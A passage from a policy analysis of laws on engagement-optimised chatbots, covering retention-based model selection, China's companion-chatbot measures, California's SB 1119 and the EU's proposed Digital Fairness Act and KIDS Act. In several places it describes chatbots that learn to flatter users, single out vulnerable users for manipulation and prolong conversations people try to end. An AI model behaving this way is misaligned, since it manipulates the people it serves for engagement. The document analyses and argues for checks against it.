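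Choosing among ten models influences behavior much less than training on millions of ratings does. Developers can select only behaviors that the candidates already have, so this process is unlikely to produce the finely targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found unless a candidate has already learned it. But engineers learn from each winner which changes users respond to, and can include more of those changes in the next candidates.

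A rule that covered only the training reward would not affect any of the 0.77-point gain. To prevent developers from selecting for retention, the rule would also have to cover the measures they use to choose between candidates, including candidate adjustments that they test separately before combining.

Companies should still be allowed to look at retention, since a sudden fall may be the first sign that a model is broken. A regulator could let them use it only as a minimum. In the example, a company might reject any candidate more than one point below the average and choose among the rest by accuracy, sycophancy tests or surveys of whether people got what they came for. If those measures were unrelated to retention, the average gain in retention would fall from 0.77 points to about 0.03. The gain would be larger if people return more often to accurate models, but the increase would then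 come from choosing for accuracy.

To enforce such a limit, the regulator would need the test results for all ten candidates and the company's written reason for its choice. The chosen model's results alone would not show whether the company had rejected a more accurate model because fewer people came back to it.

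## Chinese and US state laws against chatbots built for dependence

OpenAI has voluntarily committed not to optimize for "non-beneficial time-on-site." Since 15 July 2026, China has similarly prohibited companies that offer companion chatbots to the Chinese public from making addiction or dependence a goal of the service. California's legislature considered defining sycophancy in terms of engagement, but the law it passed in August 2026 instead lists things a chatbot may not do to a child.

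### China's 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms

China began with a rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Article 8 bars companies from building models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The rule covers short videos, search results and online shopping, as well as software that generates content. Companies must also explain the basic logic of their recommendations, let users switch personalization off, and offer a mode for minors that limits time on the service, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide by 解, 任 and 周 from the law firm Han Kun. China therefore had counterparts to both EU duties on recommender systems more than a year before the largest platforms had to comply with the Digital Services Act. It also had a ban on addictive models, which the EU law lacks.

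A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilize people must also file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's assessment of its own system. These filings give the regulator an inventory of important algorithms, but a company could describe its feed as matching videos to people's interests and leave out the ranking weights and the metric it uses to choose between versions of the algorithm. Article 8 sets no measure of addiction, so the regulator has to decide when heavy use becomes a breach.

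### The 2026 ban on dependence as a goal

Four years later, the Cyberspace Administration of China drafted a separate rule for companion chatbots. The draft, published in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), was open for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. It applied to any product that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that it "could impose significant new compliance burdens" on chatbot makers.

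The regulator and four other agencies issued narrower final measures on 10 April 2026. These measures apply only where the emotional interaction is sustained. Customer service, factual questions, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

Two provisions deal with dependence. Under Article 10, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a provider may not make it a "service goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology, or induce addiction or dependence. This is a purpose test, and its wording is usefully broad because a "service goal" could be a staff target or a launch metric as well as a term in a training formula. A company therefore could not escape the rule simply by keeping retention out of the reward. The test is hard to apply, however, because companies write down retention as a goal, not dependence.

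Article 8 avoids this problem with an effect test. It prohibits excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction, and also mentions damage to their real relationships. Translations differ on how these parts fit together. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins dependence and damage to relationships with "and", while Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats them as alternatives. City-Yuwa's version describes a sequence: the provider panders to users, they become dependent, and their relationships suffer. If a regulator has to prove the whole sequence, the provision could fail to protect lonely people, who may have few relationships to damage.

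The measures also require providers to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and to show a prominent warning when someone seems overly dependent. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the session promptly and may not prolong the conversation. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

Another rule bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information from conversations without the user's separate consent. This could make it harder for models to learn targeted manipulation. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings used information about those users to identify the vulnerable 2 percent. A thumbs-up is not sensitive by itself, but what the user disclosed before giving it often is.

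### What companies file and who checks it

A provider must assess the safety of its service before launching it or adding companion features, and after a major technical change. It must also do so when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. It sends the report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews such reports on paper every year. If a provider has not done the assessment properly, the regulator can order a new one and inspect the provider on site. Before listing a companion app, app stores must check that its provider has completed the assessment and filing.

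The assessment covers safety measures, the handling of training data, responses to users in crisis, the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, protections for minors and older people, complaints, and the correction of earlier problems. Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate category. The measures also don't require the assessment to include reward signals or launch metrics.

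Suppose a provider reports that its average user spends 70 minutes a day with a companion, up from 50 a year earlier. A provincial official can see that use grew by 40 percent but can't tell why. The company may have chosen each new version because it raised use, it may have improved the companion's memory and attracted people who like to talk, or it may have done both. To apply Article 10, the official would need the tests behind each launch. The regulator could require companies to list these tests in the report, with the measure that decided each one. The list would probably take only a few pages.

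The fines are small. Authorities can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the breach harms someone's life or health. Just Security cites an industry estimate that the Chinese companion market was worth 50 billion yuan in 2025, so the largest fine is about 0.0004% of the market's value that year. A company has much more reason to fear an order to suspend the service or an app store's refusal to list it.

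### The shutdowns of July 2026

Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom companions from three of China's most popular assistants before the regulator could apply the new measures to them. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, followed on 15 July. All three companies kept their general assistants running.

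English-language reports sometimes described these removals as a retreat from AI agents. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), for instance, refers to the suspension of "AI agent features". The companies removed characters that people talk to, but Chinese companies use the same word, 智能体, for these characters and for software that carries out tasks, as Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*.

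Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Other users had modeled their companions on dead relatives. Doubao and Qwen users had ten days' notice. The measures require a provider to tell users before it closes a service, but set no minimum notice period. A longer notice period would have been an easy way to reduce this harm.

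The measures do not forbid companions for adults, so the companies went further than the text required. They probably found it easier to remove millions of user-made characters than to show that none of them induced dependence. ByteDance also kept a companion business, directing Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for talking to characters. Chinese media said Maoxiang had its own anti-addiction system, but in the app's privacy policy of 15 July the company said only that it "may" require age verification. Minors can also register with an adult's identity or phone number. Smaller companion apps kept running too, so people who had lost a companion could move to one of them.

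Maynard reports that Shanghai's internet regulator removed more than 14,000 non-compliant companion chatbots in a campaign against "chaos in AI applications". The campaign also covered millions of pieces of prohibited content, and its published totals don't show how many chatbots, if any, the regulator removed for encouraging dependence. By early December, no Chinese authority appeared to have announced a penalty for having a forbidden "service goal". Article 10 may have influenced what companies offer, but nobody outside the government can tell how officials would prove a breach.

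### What California removed from SB 243

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. As introduced that January, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines. The requirement about encouraging use was broader because it covered any method of increasing engagement.

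The legislature removed both parts. Operators must now have a protocol for conversations about suicide and tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled. For users they know are minors, operators must also show a reminder every three hours to take a break and try to prevent sexually explicit material. The law has no purpose or effect test for engagement. An operator could train a companion chatbot solely to prolong conversations and still comply with SB 243 by meeting these requirements.

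In the same month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain behavior, such as encouraging self-harm, or of putting engagement ahead of safeguards against that behavior. A test of capability is stricter than a test of effect because an operator could fail it before its chatbot had harmed anyone. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a ban on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, since it is hard to prove that a language model can never do something. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

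### From "optimizing engagement" to "excessive praise"

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, next proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They paused it after other groups objected to its text and to bypassing the legislature. Two bills built on the proposal, AB 2023 in the Assembly and SB 1119 in the Senate.

In April 2026, AB 2023 directly addressed what chatbots are optimized for. It defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Operators would have had to prevent responses that were "excessively sycophantic", meaning likely to have "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" the user's autonomy or choice. California defines a dark pattern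 in almost the same words. Under AB 2023, a prosecutor would have had to prove both a link to engagement, through purpose or effect, and a likely effect on the child's autonomy.

The committee cited research by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did. The research also found that users trusted sycophantic chatbots more and were more eager to use them again. In a letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general made a similar point and classed "manipulating users to increase retention" as a dark pattern.

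SB 1119 became law on 10 September 2026 without the engagement definition. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from giving a child praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". This wording applies to what the chatbot writes, so a prosecutor does not have to prove what the company was optimizing for or that the flattery changed anyone's behavior.

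The same list includes discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. These rules target specific techniques, but they are well chosen because they cover several that researchers have linked to long conversations.

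From 1 July 2027, the law will also by default limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day with an operator's chatbots, and turn off push notifications and long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings, although the rules on memory are somewhat looser from the age of 16. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, including adults.

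### Weaker audits and the groups behind the changes

Both spring bills required annual independent audits. The final law requires the first audit by 1 January 2029 and later ones every two years, plus an extra audit before a substantial change that increases the risk to children.

| Provision | Spring 2026 bills | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | AB 2023 tied it to engagement | Praise out of proportion to the context |
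| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, starting by January 2029 |
| Full audit report | Goes to the attorney general | Attorney general can request it "for cause" |
| Research use of audits | Anonymized, combined data for approved researchers | No provision |
| Public summary | Yearly report by the attorney general | High-level summary by each operator |

Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. A companion app that earns $20 a year from each user could have almost 25 million users and still fall below that threshold. Large general-purpose developers will have to pay for audits first, even if a smaller app built entirely around relationships poses a greater risk of dependence.

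The legislature also dropped a general duty, found in an intermediate version, to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Companies must still assess risks before launching or substantially changing a chatbot, and mitigate them. This gives regulators an indirect way to influence what chatbots are optimized for, much as Article 35 of the Digital Services Act does. If a company's assessment found that rewarding return visits made children severely distressed, reducing that reward could be a reasonable measure. But the law defines emotional harm by its effect on "a reasonable child". A company could argue that this excludes harm to unusually vulnerable children, whom an assistant trained on user feedback might learn to single out.

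The committee's analysis lists groups' positions on AB 2023 in April. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature removed compliance duties that the coalition considered prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network objected to the costs for startups. Groups including Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill, while Encode and Children Now wanted it strengthened. The Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill did too little. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records that the institute opposed SB 1119 as well.

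The revenue threshold and the slower audits gave business groups much of what they had asked for, though the public record does not show which group won which change. The bill had already passed the Senate 39 to 0 in May, before amendments in June and August (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI supported the final version, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). A company can comply with most of the law by changing its chatbot's behavior and settings, without disclosing how it weights its training rewards.

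Penalties are much higher than in China. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The maximum penalty for negligence affecting six children would match China's largest fine. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over the listed behaviors, although a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress. Lawyers in such a suit could demand internal documents, as they did in the 2026 trials over Instagram and YouTube, so a lawsuit may reveal more about a chatbot's objective than an audit would.

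Other states also target particular behaviors. According to Just Security, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both effective 1 January 2027, protect minors from tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. New York's S3008C requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer people to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. None of these states has a general ban on inducing dependence in adults. At the federal level, the FTC issued orders in 2025 asking chatbot companies about engagement, but the orders set no limits on it.

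### Three hard examples

These wordings can lead to quite different results for the same product. The table applies them to a language tutor that counts consecutive days of practice, a companion that tells users it misses them, and an assistant trained only on users' ratings. For California, it assumes that the user counts as a child and each product counts as a companion chatbot.

| Product | China's 2026 measures | AB 2023's definition of "sycophantic" | SB 1119 |
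|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor with daily streaks | Exempt unless it offers sustained emotional interaction | Probably not covered | Possible breach if the tutor urges frequent returns |
| Companion that misses the user | Depends on the provider's goal and the effect on users | Unclear | Probable breach, because the chatbot claims an emotion |
| Assistant trained only on ratings | A forbidden goal is hard to prove; effects may suffice | Depends partly on what counts as engagement | Breach if it flatters too much; no limit on the reward |

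The tutor shows how easily a rule against retention could restrict something useful. People learn a language by practicing often, and a streak may keep them practicing through a dull week. It may also bring them back for a thirty-second exercise that keeps the count going but teaches them nothing. AB 2023's definition would not cover the streak, because a counter does not validate anyone's preferences. The tutor could violate SB 1119 by telling a child to come back every day, but the app could display the streak as a number on the screen, because the chatbot would not have suggested anything.

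A better test would compare learners with and without streaks. If the streak raised practice days by 20 percent and vocabulary scores by 10 percent, the company would have a good case for keeping it. If practice days rose but scores stayed the same, the streak would mainly help the company retain users. None of the laws requires this comparison, though a company that runs A/B tests could easily make it.

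When a companion says "I missed you", it is a greeting if the user has returned after a week, but it puts pressure on a user who is trying to say goodnight. China's rule on leaving covers the second case if the companion keeps talking after the user asks to stop. A single affectionate remark would hardly count as inducing dependence under Article 8, but thousands of them might. If the provider chose the remark because it raised return visits, the test record would be evidence under Article 10, though the provider could still argue that users can return without being dependent.

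For children, SB 1119 is clearer, because a chatbot that says "I missed you" is claiming to have a feeling. But the operator could replace that message with "It was so quiet here without you," which claims no emotion and might bring the child back just as reliably. A prosecutor could still argue that the new message suggests the child needs to return frequently, but that argument weakens with each rewording. AB 2023's definition would apply only if a court accepted that the user wanted to feel missed and that the companion validated that desire.

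The assistant is the hardest case because nobody wrote down an engagement goal. The company rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and the model learned to flatter. Under Article 10 of the Chinese measures, the company could truthfully say its goal was satisfaction. If it sold the product as a work assistant, it could also claim the exemption until users began to confide in the assistant. The effect test in Article 8 fits better, provided the regulator can show that users became dependent.

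AB 2023's effect test seems to fit this case, but the word "primary" makes it hard to apply. Suppose a more agreeable version of the assistant increases messages by 4 percent and the share of users who call its answers helpful by 6 percentage points. A court would have to decide which effect is primary, even though the two are measured in different units. Deleting "primary" would remove the need for that comparison, but the test could then cover almost any pleasant trait, since almost any such trait has some effect on engagement.

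SB 1119 avoids these questions by focusing on the praise itself. An auditor would notice within a few conversations if an assistant flattered everybody, but randomly chosen test profiles can easily miss an assistant that flatters only a few susceptible users. The auditor could do better by deliberately creating profiles of vulnerable users, or by asking what the company rewarded in training, which would point to the risk at once.

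### The industry's objections

The companies' most practical objection is that nobody can distinguish a companion chatbot people like from one they depend on. Just Security, which favors regulation, concedes that "One person's harmless comfort is another's dependency." It also cites some research finding that even brief chatbot conversations can ease loneliness, especially among isolated older people. A rule that treated every return visit as a possible sign of dependence would discourage companies from making such products.

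Dependence is hard to define, but a regulator could require companies to record warning signs, such as night-time use or withdrawal from friends, alongside retention, and to explain any launch after which both rose. This would stop companies from treating higher retention simply as a success when users are losing sleep.

A second objection is that companies could overreact to such laws by removing more than they need to. Newsom used this argument against AB 1064, and the Chinese shutdowns support it. Large companies facing an uncertain rule removed the whole feature, including companions that may have helped their users. A partial reply is that the Chinese measures came with little guidance on what a compliant companion would look like. Specific limits such as SB 1119's are easier to follow, which may be why OpenAI could accept them. But they are also easier to work around, so lawmakers who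 choose them will have to update them.

Startups have the stronger argument about costs, since an audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. But if larger companies restrict their chatbots, people might move to apps from small operators, which are exempt from audits until 2032. Instead of exempting small operators, California could have required something simpler than an audit, such as a short annual statement of what the chatbot is rewarded for in training and which measures the company uses to decide what to launch. The statement would cost little to prepare because the company must already know both.

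Companies may also claim that a chatbot's replies are speech, an argument they have used against California's feed laws. SB 1119 looks more vulnerable to that challenge than a limit on launch metrics would be, because it bans chatbots from expressing particular things. A rule about how a company selects its models would still allow affectionate replies, as long as the company did not choose them because they bring people back.

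## The EU's 2026 proposals on addictive features and emotional dependence

In 2026 the European Commission proposed two EU regulations on products that are hard to stop using. The KIDS Act, published on 17 September, covers children and includes a rule against chatbots that make them emotionally dependent. The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), published on 11 November, covers all consumers and would let them turn off features such as autoplay. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which would bind companies.

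Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still change both, and neither institution had taken a position on the DFA when it came out, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The DFA would apply 12 months after entering into force, so if it took as long as the Digital Services Act to go from proposal to signature, about 22 months, companies would have to comply from about autumn 2029.

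### Continued use as a commercial decision

The DFA would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each EU country had to write into its own law. As a regulation, the DFA would apply directly in all 27 countries. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission calls this a legal precondition for enforcing consumer law at EU level in some cases.

Under the directive, a practice is unfair mainly if it falls short of professional diligence and distorts a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. The DFA keeps this rule, and Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is also a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification, since the same interpretation had already emerged under the directive. The clarification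 still matters because someone who scrolls for an extra hour on a free app buys nothing, so a company could otherwise argue that consumer law has no decision to protect.

Article 3(3) could help with the honest assistant trained for return visits, which US law can hardly reach. The FTC would have to prove a substantial injury, whereas a European authority would have to show that the company distorted the user's decision to keep talking. If an A/B test finds that a shorter countdown before the next video raises the average session from 30 minutes to 34, the company has measured how much its design changes people's decisions to continue. But better videos could also add four minutes, so the authority, like the FTC, would need a second measure from the same test.

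The DFA also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers, under which an authority can judge a practice by its effect on the people it targets instead of on an average consumer. The new wording covers disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues value the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that "being vulnerable is no longer enough", and argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night might not meet the new standard of gravity.

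### The blacklist, the ban on circumvention and the fines

Article 10 of the DFA would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The Digital Services Act contains a similar ban, but only for online platforms. Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface, including streaming services and sellers of chatbot subscriptions. An authority would have to show a likely effect on consumers, but not intent.

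The authority also would not need to show an effect for ten blacklisted dark patterns, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing an offer. The Commission could add to the list by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. That partly answers the objection that companies invent techniques faster than legislators ban them. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal dispute over this power, because the EU treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would extend it to the whole blacklist of unfair practices, including those unrelated to digital design.

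Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the DFA's chapter on digital fairness. A company that hid the DFA's off switch or kept resetting it, as Meta did with its feed without profiling, would probably breach Article 29. It is less clear whether the article would cover a company that responded to people turning off autoplay by playing ten seconds of the next video as a "preview". An authority could argue that the preview undermines the switch, and the company could reply that the preview is a different feature.

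Breaking any rule in the chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate by itself and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, the same ceiling as under the Digital Services Act. National authorities would have a lower maximum, which each country would have to set at 4 percent or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. A company with turnover of €100 million in those countries and €10 billion worldwide could be fined €600 million in a Commission case, but only €4 million in a national one if the country chose the lowest permitted ceiling.

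### What people could switch off under Article 17

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Beijing Business Today's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), a report on the draft, adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. It describes the AI interactions as ones that simulate a human relationship to encourage people to keep interacting. Companies could leave all these features on but would have to let adults turn them off.

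Turning autoplay "off" has an obvious meaning, since the next video doesn't start until someone presses play. Turning off endless scrolling could change a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how many posts appear before a "load more" button, a number that the company might choose. With a button after every 200 posts, a person who looks at ten posts a minute would reach it after 20 minutes. With a button after every 20 posts, they would be interrupted every two minutes.

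The AI interactions are the hardest to switch off. A developer can instruct a chatbot to stop telling people it misses them, but its warmth and readiness to agree come largely from training, and an instruction may only partly suppress them. Suppose testers say goodbye to a chatbot 1,000 times with the simulated relationship switched on and 1,000 times with it off, and the chatbot tries to prolong the conversation 150 times with it on and 60 times with it off. Someone who switched the feature off would still meet the behavior about once in every 17 goodbyes. The developer could train a separate model for these people, at much greater cost. Regulators would need to decide how much of the behavior may remain.

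### Why the Commission rejected safer defaults

The Commission had considered going further. In early 2025 Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads its consumer law unit, called turning off addictive features "a real possibility", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The options then included disabling such features by default and letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations.

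In its impact assessment, the Commission examined a rule that would switch off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the rule partly for fear of disrupting business models and the consumer experience. EDRi had asked for this option in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), so the account comes from the side that lost. Even so, the assessment is direct evidence that companies' revenue counted against a stronger rule.

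The Commission has reasonable grounds for preferring an off switch to a default-off rule. Plenty of people like autoplay, for example when watching a series while cooking, and a default-off rule would make all of them change a setting in every app to protect others. Advertising pays for many free services. EU law also requires legislators to choose the least burdensome measure that achieves their aim, and an off switch leaves the decision with each adult. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, promised "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

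However, an off switch may not achieve the aim. If people treated autoplay as they treated hidden like counts in Meta's internal figures, an app with 10 million users would have 72,000 (0.72 percent) without autoplay under the Commission's rule and 3.5 million (35 percent) under the rejected one. The real shares could be quite different because autoplay is more noticeable than a like count, but the default would probably still matter more than the switch.

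The business objection to the stronger rule holds only if many people would leave autoplay off, either because they prefer it that way or because they never get round to changing it. If nearly everyone turned it back on, the rule would cost companies very little. A trial could separate the two groups who leave it off by asking people to choose with neither answer preselected. From that, the Commission could have learned whether the stronger rule threatened something consumers value or mainly income that depends on their inertia.

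According to Beijing Business Today, the Commission expects the DFA to save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035. Counting lost time as well, the benefit is €13.7 billion a year, while compliance would cost businesses €678 million a year. Benefits about 20 times the costs are a strong argument for the package as a whole. But these figures also cover hidden prices, subscriptions and other matters, so they cannot show whether default-off settings would have been worth their extra cost.

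### What the consultation found

The Commission had also asked the public. European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) summarizes 1,733 responses, leaving aside 1,594 from an organized campaign. Seventy percent wanted new binding rules on addictive design. The 1,509 people and organizations that wanted some form of EU action could then choose several measures:

| Measure | In favor | Share of the 1,509 |
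|---|---|---|
| Off by default for minors | 1,170 | 78% |
| Off by default for everyone, with the option to turn on | 877 | 58% |
| More control for consumers | 794 | 53% |
| Ban on certain features for minors | 467 | 31% |

More respondents chose the default-off rule than chose greater control, the option closer to what the Commission proposed. Of all 1,733 responses, 51 percent supported the default-off rule. Respondents volunteered, and more than a third of the consumers among them lived in the Netherlands, so they do not represent the EU population, as the Commission warns. The result still counts against the argument about consumer experience, because most of the consumers who wanted EU action were willing to give up the convenience.

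Businesses answered very differently, and no measure on the list had the support of more than 13 of the 85 large companies or 10 of the 144 business associations. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms. But if Slaughter and May is right that the Digital Services Act leaves the limit on engagement unclear, a clearer rule would help companies too. In *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte*, Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues (2026) saw relevant gaps in the law that the Digital Fairness Act could close.

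### Objections to Article 17

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the proposal, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It points out that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and says no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It also asks whether books and television would count as addictive if the test is "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

The first point matters less in consumer law than it would in medicine, because an authority can show that a design distorts decisions without diagnosing anyone, as it can with a fake countdown. The second point is stronger. Someone who stays up until three with a novel has also read to excess, so Article 17 needs a way to distinguish an absorbing book from an addictive design. One difference is that a novelist can't test many endings on each reader and print the one that keeps that person reading. A definition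 that mentioned continuous testing or personal data would capture this difference, but it would also bring the law closer to regulating how companies optimize their products.

Domínguez de Olazábal has the opposite worry, that companies will use the off switch as a defense. Some features under Article 17 might already be manipulative under Article 10 or unfair under the general rule. A company that offers a switch for such a feature could argue that users who leave the feature on have accepted it. The DFA would make a breach of Article 17 automatically unfair, but it does not follow that compliance makes a feature fair. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says so.

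Domínguez de Olazábal and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warn of a repeat of cookie banners. If every app asks about every feature, people will dismiss the questions, and companies can then cite the annoyance as a reason to weaken the law. A single phone setting that all apps had to follow would avoid most of this. People would decide about autoplay once, and companies could not steer the choice through their own prompts.

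For adults, the Commission chose neither a ban on addictive practices nor a safe default. It does propose a safe default elsewhere in the DFA, where games aimed at minors, or known to attract them, would have to keep virtual currencies off for those players until a parent approves. Before the proposal, DSA Observatory (2026) had argued for blacklisting some addictive practices outright, as the DFA does for dark patterns.

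### The KIDS Act and emotional dependence

The KIDS Act became known mainly for the age limit in Article 6(1), which would let children open their own accounts on social networks and video platforms only from the age of 15. Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* explains that this is a small part of a proposal with more than 40 articles. Other articles set detailed design requirements for social networks, video platforms, online games, app stores and AI chatbots.

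Dreyer also explains why the Commission concentrates on design. Protecting young people from harmful media used to mean judging content, which in the EU is a matter for national governments as part of cultural policy. By regulating product features rather than what a video or chatbot says, the Commission can propose one set of rules for all member states.

For chatbots, the proposal includes a duty to avoid simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would cover general chatbots as well as companion apps, which makes it broader in scope than China's 2026 measures. The broader scope is sensible for children, who may start using an assistant for homework and later confide in it about a quarrel with a friend.

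This test is based on likely effects, so a regulator would not have to prove that the provider wanted children to become dependent, which is the difficulty with China's ban on dependence as a "service goal". It also would not have to wait until a child was harmed. The test is harder to evade than California's list of forbidden behaviors, because an operator can reword an affectionate message to avoid claiming an emotion, but the new message may be just as likely to make a child dependent.

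But this flexibility makes it unclear how the rules would apply to ordinary products. An AI tutor that has a name, remembers a child's exams and asks how they went could count as simulating a relationship. Most parents would probably welcome it, and the child may look forward to talking to it. The provider would have to judge whether the child's enthusiasm is likely to develop into emotional dependence.

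The KIDS Act would overlap with existing and planned EU rules. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, points out that Article 28 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to protect minors, and the DFA was expected to cover many of the same design practices. The overlap is smaller for chatbots because Article 28 applies to online platforms, and a chatbot that does not publish its users' content usually isn't one.

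### Testing for a harm that takes months

Children become emotionally dependent on chatbots gradually, but the usual launch test lasts only a week or two. A hypothetical example shows how much such a test can miss. Suppose 0.5 percent of users become dependent each month on the current version of a chatbot, and 0.7 percent on a warmer version. The provider gives each version to 10,000 people and can identify every case of dependence.

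| Length of test | Cases, current version | Cases, warmer version | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 25 | 35 | 10 | 8 |
| Six months | 296 | 413 | 117 | 26 |

After two weeks, the difference could easily be due to chance. After six months, it is more than four times its standard error, too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The example favors the short test because it assumes that people become dependent at a steady rate from the first day, when in reality there might be no cases after two weeks.

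To test whether a chatbot's behavior harms children, a provider could remove that behavior for half of the participants in a trial and keep the current version for the rest. Nobody would face a greater risk than before, whereas it would be unethical to give thousands of children a warmer chatbot to find out whether it harms them. The provider would need parents' consent and a rule for stopping the trial early if one group did clearly worse.

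It would also have to decide what counts as a case of dependence. Better signs than minutes of use would be that a child has tried and failed to cut down, sees friends less than before, or becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. A child may spend an hour a day practising French verbs without being dependent. It would need to follow up children who drop out, because if the most dependent children are those whose parents delete the app, a survey of remaining users would make the product look safer than it is.

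A six-month trial is long for companies that update their models every few weeks. A provider could run one long trial to find early signs that predict later dependence, such as conversations after midnight in the second week, and then check each new version for those signs. These signs would be proxies and could mislead. If engineers tuned the chatbot to end conversations at 11:55 p.m., conversations after midnight would fall even if children were just as attached to it.

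Testers can cheaply supplement studies of real users by having another model play a 13-year-old across a hundred conversations and checking whether the chatbot discourages other friendships or resists ending the conversation. The simulated users should include lonely and anxious children, since a chatbot may behave badly only with them. These tests can find behavior likely to create dependence, but measuring how often dependence follows requires a study of real users.

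### Whether the proposals reach the objective

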